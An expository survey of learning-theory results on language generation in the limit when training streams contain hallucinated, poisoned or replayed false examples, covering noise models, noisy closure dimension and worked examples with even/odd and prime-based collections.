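# How much false or poisoned data a learned generator can tolerate: noise models and training on model-generated data

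## How errors from other models enter training data, and how theory describes the problem

A generative language model produces new text after training on a large body of existing text. People wrote nearly all of that text until a few years ago, but developers now also train on the output of other models. This output can contain *hallucinations*, or text that looks plausible but is wrong, such as an invented citation or code that does not run. Attackers can also *poison* the data by planting documents where developers will collect them, to change what the trained model does. Researchers have studied how much false or planted text a model can train on and still produce valid new text. They have used experiments, measurements of real text collections and, since 2024, a branch of learning theory called "language generation in the limit", which gives exact answers for an idealised learner.

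### Where the errors come from

One source of errors is the model's own output, which users post on the web, where the developer's next crawl collects it as training data for the successor model. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) call this *replay* in *Language Generation with Replay*. They argue that it is becoming more likely because training runs are close to consuming much of the public text online and the volume of machine-written text on the web keeps growing. Developers respond with data cleaning, watermarks (hidden marks that make a model's output recognisable later), rules on synthetic data, or what the paper calls "blissful ignorance". Replayed text that is correct adds nothing new, but a replayed hallucination becomes an example for the next model to imitate. The loss of quality or variety that can follow is called model collapse.

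Errors can also enter training data from other people's models. In *distillation*, a developer deliberately trains one model on the outputs of another, but developers also collect such outputs unintentionally from the web. These errors do not depend on the new model's own outputs. In poisoning, a person chooses the false examples with an aim in mind.

In *Generation from Noisy Examples*, Raman and Raman (2025) brought the last two worries into the theory. Earlier work had assumed that every example in the training stream was valid. They call this unrealistic because developers often train large language models on the possibly hallucinated outputs of other such models and, more generally, because a generative model should withstand contamination and poisoning attacks. They use one noise model for both problems, in which an adversary inserts a finite number of invalid examples anywhere in the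 stream and the learner does not find out which ones they are.

The theory treats a careless model and a hostile person alike. A guarantee against every possible placement of false examples also covers hallucinations that enter the data by accident. Impossibility proofs carry over less easily, because a model that hallucinates on a website does not study the learner first. The adversary in this theory may examine and simulate the learner before choosing what to show it, as Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) note in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*.

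### The generation game

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the framework, a game between an adversary, who supplies examples, and a *generator*, which can be any procedure that reads a finite sequence of examples and outputs a string.

1. Both sides have the same *collection* of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. A language here is simply an infinite set of strings.
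2. The adversary secretly picks one of them as the *target language*, K.
3. The adversary reveals strings of K one at a time. The order is free and repeats are fine, but every string of K has to turn up eventually.
4. After each example the generator outputs one string.
5. The generator succeeds if there is some finite time after which every output belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples.

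Success in this sense is called *generation in the limit*. Mistakes before the success time do not count. The generator gets no feedback, so it may reach that time without any sign that it has. It can check whether a string belongs to a given language on the list, such as L₇, but it cannot check membership in K because it has no way to determine which entry on the list is K. The languages must be infinite because the generator would run out of new strings in a finite one.

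The theory leaves the meaning of "valid" open. K could be the grammatical sentences of English, the programs that compile, or the true statements about chemistry, and a hallucination is then an output outside K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see an analogue of hallucination in the early rounds of their algorithm, when its outputs belong to a candidate language that fits the examples so far but are not in K.

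The game has no probabilities. A language model learns from how often things occur, but in the game a string that appears a thousand times carries no more information than one that appears once. According to *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026), whenever some generator succeeds on a collection, so does one that uses only the set of strings that have appeared, ignoring order and repetition. This equivalence holds for clean streams. The basic game cannot express whether frequency would help a learner spot false examples.

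### Why generating is easier than identifying

The game is a variation on *identification in the limit*, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967. Gold asked whether a learner who sees the same kind of stream can eventually name the target language correctly and never change its answer again. He proved this impossible in general, even for regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton accepts.

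Kleinberg and Mullainathan adapt an example from the older literature in which an adversary makes the learner guess wrong infinitely often. The collection contains every infinite arithmetic progression of integers, whether it runs upward from a starting point or in both directions. The adversary starts at some negative number and counts upward. Eventually the learner must guess "all integers from that number up", because that would be the right answer if the adversary continued forever. When it does, the adversary reveals the next lower integer and resumes counting upward from where it left off. If the adversary repeats this without end, the stream covers all the integers, so the target is the full set and each of those guesses was wrong.

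In 1980 Dana Angluin determined exactly which collections avoid this problem. As Li and colleagues restate her condition, every language L in the collection must have a finite "tell-tale" subset, and no proper subset of L that is also in the collection may contain that tell-tale. Few interesting collections meet this condition. The set of all integers has no tell-tale here, because any finite set of integers is also contained in a progression that starts just below its smallest member.

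Generating from the same progressions is easy. Once the generator has received two integers, say 10 and 16, it can output 22, 28, 34 and so on, because any progression that contains both 10 and 16 also contains those. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) contrasts identification, which requires recovering the whole target, with generation, which requires recovering only an infinite subset.

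Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem is that this works for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be written out as a list. The regular languages form such a collection, and so do the context-free languages. A short sketch of the proof shows where false examples would do damage.

A generator that always uses the first *consistent* language on the list, meaning the first that contains every example so far, may produce strings outside K forever if a language that properly contains K comes before K on the list. Every valid example also belongs to that larger language, so none can rule it out, and the generator never moves past it to K.

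Kleinberg and Mullainathan look instead for *critical* languages. A language is critical if it is consistent and lies inside every consistent language that precedes it on the list. Any language before K that does not contain all of K lacks some string of K, and it becomes inconsistent when that string eventually appears in the stream. Only finitely many languages come before K, so after a finite time every consistent one contains K, and K is critical from then on. Each critical language lies inside the earlier critical ones. At step t the generator takes the last critical language among the first t on the list and outputs a new string from it. Once K is among these critical languages, the last one is either K or a subset of K, so the output is valid even though the generator never determines which.

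The algorithm may generate from ever sparser parts of K and still succeed. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generator for English that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on, which meets the definition of success. As *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) summarizes, generation in the limit rules out hallucination in the long run but not mode collapse, the shrinking of output to a few kinds of thing. Work on *density*, the fraction of the target that the outputs cover, aims to fix this.

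The argument also requires K to be consistent with the data at every step, which holds only if every example is valid. A single false string makes K inconsistent, and this algorithm then permanently discards K, even though it is the right answer. This is a weakness of the algorithm, and the task itself may still be possible.

### Three strengths of success

Generation in the limit puts no bound on how long success may take. Li and colleagues define two stronger notions by restricting what the success time may depend on. They measure time by the number of distinct examples seen, because an adversary could otherwise stall by repeating one string. The table lists the known results for clean data.

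| Notion | The success time may depend on | Collections for which it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | the collection only | every finite collection, some infinite ones |
| Non-uniform generation | the collection and the target | every countable collection, some uncountable ones |
| Generation in the limit | the collection, the target and the order of examples | every countable collection, more of the uncountable ones |

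Each notion is strictly weaker than the one above it. One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples separates the top two rows. The collection contains every language made up of an upward arithmetic progression and an arbitrary finite set of stray integers. No fixed number of examples is enough for the whole collection, because all the examples so far might be strays. But if the target has m members no larger than its largest stray, then after m + 2 distinct examples the two largest must both belong to the progression. The generator can then safely continue upward by repeatedly adding the difference between them. The number m depends on the target but not on the order in which the adversary presents the examples. The strays behave much like noise, except that they count as valid.

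Uniform generation relies on the *closure* of a set of examples, which is the set of strings that belong to every language consistent with those examples. K is one of these languages, so the generator can safely output any string in the closure that the adversary has not yet shown. Li and colleagues define the *closure dimension* as the largest number of distinct examples that can have a finite closure. Uniform generation is possible exactly when this dimension is finite, and one more distinct example than the dimension is then always enough.

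A collection of two languages is enough to show how this works. One contains the even numbers (2, 4, 6, 8 and so on), and the other contains the odd numbers plus 2 and 4, so they share only 2 and 4.

Suppose the adversary shows 2. Both languages are consistent, and the generator can safely answer 4. Now the adversary shows 4 as well. Both languages are still consistent, but the closure is {2, 4}, and all of it has been shown. An answer of 6 is wrong if the target is the odd language, and 7 is wrong if it is the even one. No strategy can guarantee a correct answer, because the examples are the same in both cases. A third distinct example identifies the target. For example, after a 6 the target must be the even numbers and 8 is safe, while after a 7 it must be the odd language and 9 is safe.

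Three examples are therefore enough whatever the adversary does, but two are not. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general bound for finite collections gives the same figure. Their bound is m + 1 distinct examples, where m is the size of the largest finite intersection of languages from the collection, which is 2 here. Any m + 1 examples suffice because the languages consistent with them have at least those m + 1 strings in common. No finite intersection is that large, so these languages must have infinitely many strings in common.

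The last step in the example used the third number to rule out a language. If that number might be false, the inference no longer holds.

### Inserting, omitting and replacing

*Contamination* can mean that the stream includes *noisy strings*, which do not belong to K, or that it has *omissions*, which are strings of K that never appear. Let K be the even numbers again, with a clean stream that begins 2, 4, 6, 8, 10.

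- With an insertion the stream might begin 2, 4, 7, 6, 8, 10. The 7 is a noisy string, and every even number still arrives.
- With an omission it might begin 2, 4, 8, 10, and the 6 never comes.
- With a replacement it might begin 2, 4, 7, 8, 10. The 7 has taken the place of the 6, which is a noisy string and an omission at once.

Raman and Raman's model of noisy generation in the limit allows insertions but not omissions, as in the older research on identification from "noisy texts". This seems about right for a poisoned page that an attacker adds to the web. It fits less well when someone edits an existing page and the correct version disappears, or when a quality filter throws out good documents along with the bad. Mehrotra and colleagues object more broadly that no corpus could contain every correct statement, so real training data always have omissions as well as errors.

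Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study omissions by themselves. Their adversary may leave out strings of K, even infinitely many, as long as infinitely many remain. A few omissions are harmless for countable collections, but they construct uncountable collections for which a single omission, or a single noisy string, makes generation in the limit impossible. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, prove that one noisy string also does harm under the two stronger notions of success.

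### Counting errors and measuring their share

The *noise level* is the number of noisy strings in the infinite stream. Raman and Raman let the adversary choose any finite noise level and do not reveal it to the generator. Bai and colleagues also study generators for a fixed noise level i, which must work when the stream contains at most i noisy strings.

Mehrotra and colleagues define the *noise rate* as the fraction of the first n examples that are noisy, and study how it changes as n grows. If the noise level is finite, the noise rate always falls towards zero. It can also fall towards zero when the noise level is infinite. Suppose that the examples at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are false. Among the first 1,024 examples, 11 are noisy, about 1 per cent. Among the first 1,048,576, 21 are noisy, about 0.002 per cent. If every tenth example is false, the rate stays near 10 per cent,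 and Mehrotra and colleagues treat this as a separate case of constant noise.

A real corpus is finite, so it has both a count and a share of false documents, and which theorem applies depends on which of the two stays constant as the corpus grows. Suppose that 500 of 5 million documents are false, a share of 0.01 per cent. If the developer adds 5 million clean documents, the count stays at 500 and the share halves. If the new documents are false at the same rate as the old ones, the count doubles and the share stays the same. An attacker who can plant only a fixed number of pages resembles a finite noise level. Hallucinations that make up a steady share of the web resemble a constant noise rate, which is the harder case.

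Nobody can compute the share of omissions among the first n examples, because a string that is missing so far may still appear later. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore mostly distinguish between finitely many omissions and arbitrary ones. Where they need a finer measure, they fix an order for the strings of K and measure the fraction of K, along that order, that the adversary ever shows.

Racca and colleagues model replay as a game in which each example is either a string in K or an earlier output of the generator. The adversary is stronger than one with a finite noise level because it can replay outputs without limit, but weaker because it cannot invent false strings. A replayed output counts as noise only if it was a hallucination, so the amount of noise available to the adversary depends on the generator's mistakes.

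## Proofs about a finite number of inserted false examples

A false example undermines the reasoning about the even and odd numbers, because the third number in the stream may no longer rule out a language. The generator can often make up for this with more examples. Raman and Raman proved that for every countable collection, some generator succeeds despite any finite number of false strings, without information about how many there are or where they occur. For finite collections, they also bounded the number of examples the generator needs.

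### The insertion model

The adversary picks a target K and a finite noise level n, and inserts up to n strings from outside K anywhere in the stream. Every appearance counts towards n, so a false string that appears three times uses three insertions, and no false string can appear infinitely often.

This noise model is much older than large language models. Schäfer (1985), Fulk and Jain (1989) and Stephan (1997) used it to study identification in the limit. Jain (1994) allowed infinitely many false strings but limited how densely they occur.

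With noise, the number of examples a generator needs to succeed may depend on the noise level as well as on the target and the order of the stream. The table lists Raman and Raman's four main notions from strongest to weakest.

| Notion | The number of distinct examples may depend on | Collections for which it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, noise-independent | the collection only | those whose languages all share infinitely many strings |
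| Uniform, noise-dependent | the collection and the noise level | every finite collection, some infinite ones |
| Non-uniform, noise-dependent | the collection, the noise level and the target | every countable collection, some uncountable ones |
| Noisy generation in the limit | all of these and the stream itself | every countable collection, some uncountable ones |

Of the four guarantees, only noisy generation in the limit requires every string of K to appear in the stream. The other three hold even when the adversary leaves out valid strings, provided that enough distinct examples arrive. False examples count toward that number, because the generator cannot distinguish them from valid ones.

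### Why the number of examples must depend on the noise level

One language from the clean game consists of the even numbers, and the other consists of the odd numbers together with 2 and 4. Suppose someone offers a generator for this pair and promises that 100 distinct examples are always enough, whatever the noise level.

The adversary shows the numbers from 1 to 100. If the target is the even language, the 50 odd numbers are noise. If it is the odd language, the 48 even numbers other than 2 and 4 are noise. The rules allow either amount because both are finite. The generator must output a number above 100, and every such number is missing from one of the two languages. A generator is a fixed function, so the adversary can work out this answer in advance and choose the language that lacks it as the target. The same argument applies if the generator is promised a million examples.

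The argument works whenever the languages have only finitely many strings in common. The adversary shows all the common strings and then adds arbitrary strings until it reaches the promised number. If the languages have infinitely many strings in common, the generator can output those and ignore the data. Raman and Raman prove that a uniform guarantee independent of the noise level is possible in exactly this case, which is of little interest because the generator has nothing to learn.

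Bai and colleagues proved that this kind of noisy generation is equivalent to generation without any examples. Suppose a generator with the noise-independent guarantee receives a list of all possible strings, one at a time. Any finite beginning of this list could also begin a noisy stream for every language in the collection. The generator's outputs must therefore eventually be valid for all the languages at once, even though the list gives no information about the target.

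The same equivalence holds when the number of examples may depend on the target but not on the noise level. A countable collection has this weaker guarantee exactly when every finite group of its languages shares infinitely many strings. A collection of two languages, the even numbers and the odd numbers, fails this condition because the two share no strings.

### The noisy closure

On clean data, the generator can discard any language that lacks one of the examples. At noise level n, the target itself may lack up to n of them, so given d distinct examples, the generator keeps every language that contains at least d − n of them. The *noisy closure* at level n is the set of strings that belong to all the languages it keeps. If the adversary has inserted at most n false strings, the target is one of these languages, so every string in the noisy closure is valid. At n = 0, the noisy closure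 is the ordinary closure.

At a higher n, the generator keeps more languages, which have fewer strings in common. The noisy closure may be finite, in which case the adversary can show all of it and leave the generator without a safe answer. Raman and Raman define the *Noisy Closure dimension* at level n, written NC_n, as the largest d for which some d distinct examples have a finite noisy closure at level n and let the generator keep at least one language. If there is no largest d, NC_n is infinite.

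Uniform noise-dependent generation is possible exactly when NC_n is finite for every n. Suppose instead that NC_n is infinite for some n, and that a generator is guaranteed to succeed at noise level n after a certain number of examples. The adversary can find at least that many examples with a finite noisy closure. It shows the generator these examples and then the rest of the closure. The generator's next new string lies outside the closure, so some language that contains all but at most n of the examples does not contain that string. The adversary makes this language the target, so the generator's string is wrong and the number of false examples stays within the noise level.

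Suppose that NC_n is finite for every n. A generator given the noise level n could wait for NC_n + 1 distinct examples and then output unseen strings from the noisy closure, which is infinite from then on. Raman and Raman's generator doesn't need to be given n, because it raises its assumed noise level as examples accumulate. At each step it finds the highest level m, up to the number of steps so far, for which the number of distinct examples exceeds NC_m. It then outputs an unseen string from the noisy closure at level m.

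Once the assumed level reaches the true level, the target is among the candidate languages and every output is valid. Outputs stay valid if the assumed level rises further, because the closure shrinks but remains infinite. The generator needs NC_n + 1 distinct examples, or n if that is larger, and no generator can succeed with fewer than NC_n.

### A worked example

For the even language and the odd language with 2 and 4, NC_n is 2n + 2. The adversary can keep both languages possible by showing 2, 4, n other even numbers and n odd numbers. Each language then lacks n of the examples, and the only strings they share, 2 and 4, have already appeared. After one more distinct number, one of the languages lacks n + 1 examples and is ruled out. So 2n + 3 is the smallest number of distinct examples that is always enough.

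At noise level 1, this means five examples. Suppose the stream begins 2, 4, 6, 7. Either the 7 is false and the target is the even language, or the 6 is false and the target is the odd language, and no answer is safe in both cases. If the fifth number is 8, the odd language is ruled out because it lacks both 6 and 8 and only one example can be false, so the generator can safely answer 10. If the fifth number is 9, the even language is ruled out in the same way, and 11 is safe.

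At noise level 250, the generator needs 503 distinct examples, almost half of which may be false. Each extra false string adds two examples to the total: the false string itself and a valid one to outvote it.

### The bound for finite collections

A similar counting argument bounds NC_n for any finite collection. Let q be the number of languages and d the size of the largest finite intersection among them. Each language in play at level n lacks at most n of the examples, so at most nq examples are missing from one or more of these languages. Out of nq + d + 1 distinct examples, at least d + 1 must therefore belong to all of them. No finite intersection is that large, so the noisy closure, which is the intersection of these languages, is infinite. Therefore NC_n is at most nq + d. With no noise, d + 1 examples are enough, which matches Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result.

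The pair of even and odd languages reaches the bound, since q and d are both 2. For other collections the bound can be much too high. For example, if the three languages are the multiples of 2, of 4 and of 8, the multiples of 8 are valid whichever language is the target, so NC_n is 0 at every noise level.

The bound also limits the share of false examples. Of the nq + d + 1 examples it requires, n may be false, which is always less than one in q. With ten languages, the guarantee therefore covers a false share of just under 10 per cent when it takes effect. If new distinct examples keep arriving after that, the share can only fall, because the number of false ones is limited.

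In many collections d matters far more than the noise. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) derived bounds for languages recognised by finite automata, which read a string letter by letter and move between a fixed number of states. For two languages over a two-letter alphabet, each with an automaton of at most ten states, the bound for clean data is 2¹⁹ (524,288) examples if the automata can never return to a state they have left. Without this restriction it is 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. In both cases 250 false strings add 500 to the bound.

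These are upper bounds, but for the restricted automata Butoi and Cotterell also construct a pair of languages with exactly 184,755 strings in common, so a learner can actually need a very large number of examples. For this pair too, each false string adds two to the number of examples needed. The number of extra examples needed per false string in the worst case thus depends on how many candidate languages there are, not on how complicated they are.

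### Infinite collections with a uniform guarantee

Some infinite collections also have a finite NC_n at every level. One is the collection of arithmetic progressions described earlier, which run upward from a starting point or in both directions. Suppose the examples are 10, 16 and 21, and at most one is false. Then the target contains at least two of them.

- If it contains 10 and 16, its step divides 6, and it contains every sixth number from 16 on.
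- If it contains 16 and 21, its step divides 5, and it contains every fifth number from 21 on.
- If it contains 10 and 21, its step divides 11, and it contains every eleventh number from 21 on.

The number 76 satisfies all three conditions, so the generator can output it without knowing which example is false, or whether any is. In general, 2n + 1 distinct examples are enough for any noise level n ≥ 1. Any two progressions that each contain all but at most n of these examples must share at least one of them. By the Chinese remainder theorem, all such progressions then have infinitely many numbers in common.

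This safety reduces the variety of the generator's output. If 10 and 16 are certainly valid, every sixth number after 16 is safe. If the examples are 10, 16 and 21, and one of them may be false, the safe numbers are 76, 406, 736 and so on, only one in every 330.

In other infinite collections, a single false string breaks the uniform guarantee, even where one clean example would have been enough. Li and Zhang have since characterised the collections that keep the guarantee at a given noise level.

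### Any countable collection tolerates any finite noise

Many countable collections have no uniform guarantee even on clean data, so in the general result the number of examples must be allowed to depend on the target. Researchers have proved this result in at least three ways, which differ in how long the generator may take and what information it needs about the languages.

Raman and Raman reduce the problem to finite collections by increasing the number of languages and the assumed noise level together. At stage i, their generator considers only the first i languages on the list and assumes a noise level of i. It enters this stage once it has seen more distinct examples than NC_i for those languages, and then outputs from their noisy closure at level i. By the bound for finite collections, i² + d_i + 1 distinct examples are enough to enter stage i, where d_i is the size of the largest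 finite intersection among the first i languages. Eventually i passes both the target's position on the list and the true noise level. From then on, the generator considers the target and allows for enough noise, so its outputs are valid.

Suppose the target is tenth on the list. With three false strings, the generator has to reach stage 10, which takes at most 101 + d₁₀ examples. With 250 false strings, it has to reach stage 250, and the bound becomes 62,501 + d₂₅₀. The bound does not depend on where the false strings occur in the stream. Raman and Raman remark that noisy generation "comes for free" among countable collections. The false strings do not make generation impossible for these collections, but the generator may need many more examples.

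**Using only the recent half of the examples.** In the other proof, the generator looks only at the most recent half of the distinct examples. Because the number of false strings is finite, the last one eventually drops out of that half, and a generator designed for clean data can then take over.

Suppose that the stream is 7, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and that the target is the even language. There are six distinct examples, so the algorithm passes the last three, 6, 8 and 10, to the clean-data generator. These identify the even language, and the generator may well output 2, which is not among its inputs. But 2 has already appeared in the older half of the stream, so the algorithm adds 2 to the input and runs the generator again. The generator now outputs 4, which has also appeared, so the algorithm adds it too. The next output is 12, which is new, and the algorithm outputs it. The input stays valid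 throughout because the generator produces valid outputs from valid input. The repetition must end because the older half contains only finitely many examples.

The clean-data generator must succeed regardless of the order of the examples, because the recent half is an arbitrary selection from K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is unsuitable because an adversary can choose an order that delays its success arbitrarily long. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, gave a suitable generator for every countable collection, and Li and colleagues found one independently. At step t, Charikar and Pabbaraju's generator takes the first t languages on the list and discards those that do not contain every example. It then intersects the remaining languages in order while the intersection stays infinite, and outputs an unseen string from the result.

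The recent-half algorithm can be very slow if a false string comes late. Suppose the adversary shows a million distinct even numbers and then 7. The 7 stays in the recent half until about two million distinct numbers have appeared, and until then neither language fits that half. The noisy closure gives a safe answer throughout, because the even language lacks only one of the examples while the odd language lacks nearly all of them. The recent-half proof therefore establishes only generation in the limit, but it also applies to uncountable collections that allow non-uniform generation on clean data.

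Raman and Raman add another result for uncountable collections. Suppose that a collection splits into finitely many groups and that the languages within each group share infinitely many strings. An example is the collection of all sets of whole numbers that contain every even number or every odd number. The generator lists each group's shared strings in order and checks how many strings from the start of each list have appeared without a gap. It then outputs the next missing string from the list with the longest unbroken run. If the target lacks an odd number, the run of odd numbers can continue past it only if the adversary inserts that number as noise. The adversary can insert only finitely many, so if the target lacks infinitely many odd numbers, that run eventually stops and the run of even numbers overtakes it for good.

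Bai and colleagues constructed an uncountable collection for which the generator has to know the noise level. For each fixed level, some generator succeeds, but no single generator succeeds at every level. This cannot happen with countable collections.

**Adding every finite edit of every language.** Mehrotra and colleagues found a shorter proof that enlarges the collection of candidate languages. A stream that begins 7, 2, 4, 6, 8 is corrupted if the target language is the even numbers, but clean if it is "the even numbers and 7". They add every language that can be made from a candidate by adding finitely many strings and removing finitely many others. The larger collection is still countable, because a countable set has only countably many finite subsets, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm works on it.

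The algorithm eventually outputs only unseen members of the edited language, which here consists of the even numbers and 7. The adversary has already shown 7, so every unseen member is even. In general, all the false strings have appeared after some finite time, and from then on any unseen string in the edited language belongs to the real target. Removing strings from the target accounts for omissions in the same way, so the proof covers finitely many omissions as well as the noise.

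This fixes a weakness of the original algorithm, which permanently discards the target after one false string. The edited languages are needed because there may be no single language on the original list that is safe to generate from. Mehrotra and colleagues give an example with two languages, one containing every positive whole number except 1 and the other containing every positive whole number except 2. If the stream contains every positive whole number, either 1 or 2 is false, but the generator can't tell which. Each language contains the number the other leaves out, so whichever one the generator chooses may contain an invalid string. The generator can still safely output any unseen number greater than 2.

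### What the generator must be able to compute

The finite-edit proof also settled a question that Raman and Raman had left open. Their theorems allow a generator to be any function from examples to strings, even one that no computer could evaluate. They asked whether an algorithm could tolerate finite noise if it could get information about the languages only through *membership queries*, such as "does this string belong to the seventh language on the list?".

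Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can run on membership queries. It has to determine whether one language contains another, which no finite number of queries can settle. As Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, the algorithm instead compares the two languages on only the first m strings, using 2m queries, and increases m as it runs. Queries about the original languages are also enough for the enlarged collection, because the algorithm can check whether a string belongs to an edited language by looking it up in the two finite lists of edits and, if it is in neither, making one query about the original language.

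The noisy closure requires more information than membership queries provide, because the generator has to know whether an intersection is infinite. This need extends beyond Raman and Raman's proof. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that membership queries alone are not enough for non-uniform generation, even when the data is clean and the collection has only two languages. The algorithm would need further information about the collection at the start.

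The finite-edit algorithm therefore has no limit on the number of examples it needs that holds for every order of the stream. For the even and odd languages, it replaces a collection of two languages with an infinite collection, so the guarantee of five examples at noise level 1 no longer holds. The choice of false strings can also matter, because the algorithm must reach the edited language that matches them.

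### What "eventually" leaves open

All of these theorems guarantee success after a finite time, but for most infinite collections no single number of examples is enough for every target. On clean data, Charikar and Pabbaraju's generator may need as many examples as the target's position in the list of languages, or more if the target has a large finite intersection with earlier languages. It needs only one if the target is first. Reordering the list can put any language first, so no generator is the fastest for every target.

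The order in which languages are listed can greatly change how many examples a generator needs. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation*, describe a collection in which the second language shares 100 strings with the third and a different 100 with the fourth. With this order, the generator needs 101 examples for the third language and 101 for the fourth. Moving the second language after them reduces this to at most three each, without increasing the number for any other language. They therefore look for generators that cannot use fewer examples for one target language without using more for another. They construct such generators for any finite initial part of the list, and their method also works with noisy examples.

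Finite collections have a single bound for all targets, but it may be far too large to use. Charikar and Pabbaraju suggest thinking of each language as the set of strings that a language model could produce with one setting of its parameters. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion settings. If q is that number, then at a noise level of 1 the bound nq + d exceeds any possible amount of training data. A real model may need far fewer examples, but the theorem does not imply this.

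Even a small bound does not let the generator determine whether it has succeeded, because the bound depends on the noise level. With the even and odd languages, the outputs are certain to be valid after 503 distinct examples if at most 250 of them were false, but the generator cannot check this condition. If 500 of the examples were even, that would suggest the even language, but an adversary with a high enough noise level could have produced the same stream for the odd language.

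Arenas, Barceló, Cofré and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Generation* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient number of examples for every pair of infinite context-free languages, even when the data is clean. A context-free language is one that a grammar of nested phrases can describe, such as the set of strings of correctly matched brackets. The proof uses pairs of grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings, where t is the number of steps a given computer program takes to halt. A computable bound on the number of examples would also bound t. We could then decide whether the program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. Butoi and Cotterell extended the result to noisy examples, where a sufficient number exists for each pair of languages and each noise level, but no general method can find it.

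## Proofs about the cost of a single corrupted example

For the pair of even and odd languages, each false string increases the number of examples the generator needs by two. In infinite collections, the first false string can eliminate a guarantee that needed only one example. But if a uniform or non-uniform guarantee still holds with one false string, it holds with any finite number of them.

### A collection built on the prime numbers

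Raman and Raman use a countable collection of languages to show the damage a single corrupted example can do. The strings are the primes and their negated powers. Each prime forms a family with its negated powers, so the family of 7 is 7, −7, −49, −343 and so on. For each prime, the collection has one language, which contains every string outside that prime's family.

On clean data, one example is enough. If it is 7, the target cannot be the language without the 7 family. Every other language contains the whole family, so the generator can output −7, −49, −343 and so on forever. The same argument works for any other first example.

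If one string may be false, the adversary can show the first thousand primes. Each language lacks at most one of them, so the generator cannot rule out any language. No answer is safe, because every string is absent from the language that leaves out its family. If the generator answers −49, the target may be the language without the 7 family, in which case the 7 was false. If it answers with a new prime, the target may be the language without that prime's family. All thousand examples would then be valid, and the generator would have failed only because it had to allow for a false one. A million primes would help no more than a thousand, so NC₁ is infinite and no number of examples gives a uniform guarantee.

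With noise, the generator can no longer conclude that a language is not the target just because the language lacks an example. On clean data, it needed to make that inference only once. If one string may be false, the generator needs two examples from the same family, such as 7 and −49, to rule out a language, and the adversary can delay showing such a pair for an arbitrarily long time.

For each target, some number of distinct examples is still enough, as it must be for a countable collection, but no single number is enough for all targets. After d distinct examples, the generator can output an unseen negated power of the prime numbered d + 1, which only one language lacks. If the target leaves out the family of the hundredth prime, every output is therefore valid from the hundredth distinct example on, however many of the examples are false.

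### Why a second false string changes nothing

Li and Zhang proved that a collection with a uniform guarantee at noise level 1 has one at every finite noise level. The key step is an inequality for the noisy closure dimension, which holds for every n of 2 or more:

NC₍ₙ₋₁₎ ≥ ⌊√NCₙ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a set of 100 examples has a finite noisy closure at level 2, which lets the adversary use up all the safe answers. The inequality then implies that some set of at least ten strings has a finite noisy closure at level 1. The proof finds such a set of ten as follows.

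1. Split the 100 examples into ten groups of ten, in such a way that at least one language lacks no more than one string from each group.
2. If some group has a finite noisy closure at level 1, its ten strings are the ones required.
3. Otherwise every group has infinitely many safe strings at level 1. Pick one from each group, all different.
4. Take any language that lacks at most two of the 100 examples. It can lack two strings from at most one group. It lacks at most one string from each of the other nine groups, so it contains the strings picked for those nine.
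5. Every language that was possible for the 100 examples at level 2 therefore lacks at most one of the ten picked strings, and is possible for them at level 1. Allowing more languages can only shrink what they have in common, so the ten picked strings have a finite noisy closure too.

If NCₙ is finite for one noise level n, it is also finite for the next, so a finite NC₁ makes NC₂, NC₃ and all later values finite. Raman and Raman's condition for uniform noise-dependent generation is that NCₙ be finite for every n, so it is enough to check that NC₁ is finite.

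The argument cannot be extended from level 1 to clean data, because Step 4 always allows for one picked string outside the language, and clean data contain no such strings. No other proof could make this extension either, since the primes collection needs one example on clean data but has an infinite NC₁.

The equivalence establishes what is possible, but not how many more examples each extra false string requires. For finite collections, each further false string adds only one example per language to the bound. For infinite collections, the inequality only implies that NCₙ + 1 ≤ (NC₍ₙ₋₁₎ + 1)². This bound can be loose. For the even and odd languages, NC₁ is 4, so the inequality allows an NC₂ of up to 24 and an NC₃ of up to 624, while the true values are 6 and 8. Li and Zhang give no collection in which NCₙ grows anywhere near that fast.

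### When the number of examples may depend on the target

Raman and Raman asked whether every collection with a non-uniform guarantee on clean data keeps that guarantee under finite noise. Every countable collection does, so any counterexample must be uncountable. Li and Zhang found one that loses the guarantee when the data contains a single false string.

The strings form a grid with infinitely many columns, each infinitely long. A language is any union of one or more whole columns. If the data is clean, the column containing the first example belongs to the target language, so the generator can output strings from that column forever.

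To defeat a generator at noise level 1, Li and Zhang try it on a series of lists. The first list has one string from one column, the second has one from each of two new columns, the third has one from each of three new ones, and so on. The adversary can again work out the generator's answers in advance.

Suppose that for infinitely many lists, the answer lies in one of the list's own columns. The adversary then builds a target from the columns of all those lists, except the columns that contain the answers. Each list could be the start of a stream for this target that contains one false string, and the answer to each list is wrong.

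Otherwise, all but finitely many answers lie outside their own lists' columns. The adversary can then choose infinitely many lists whose columns contain none of the answers to the chosen lists, and take the union of these columns as the target. Every example in the chosen lists is then valid, but the answers are again wrong. In either case, the generator fails after arbitrarily long lists, so no number of examples is enough for this one target.

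The same collection is easy to generate from in the limit, because the generator only has to answer from the column of the latest example. It makes its last mistake when it sees the last false string. No bound on when that happens can be set in advance, because the adversary decides when the false string comes.

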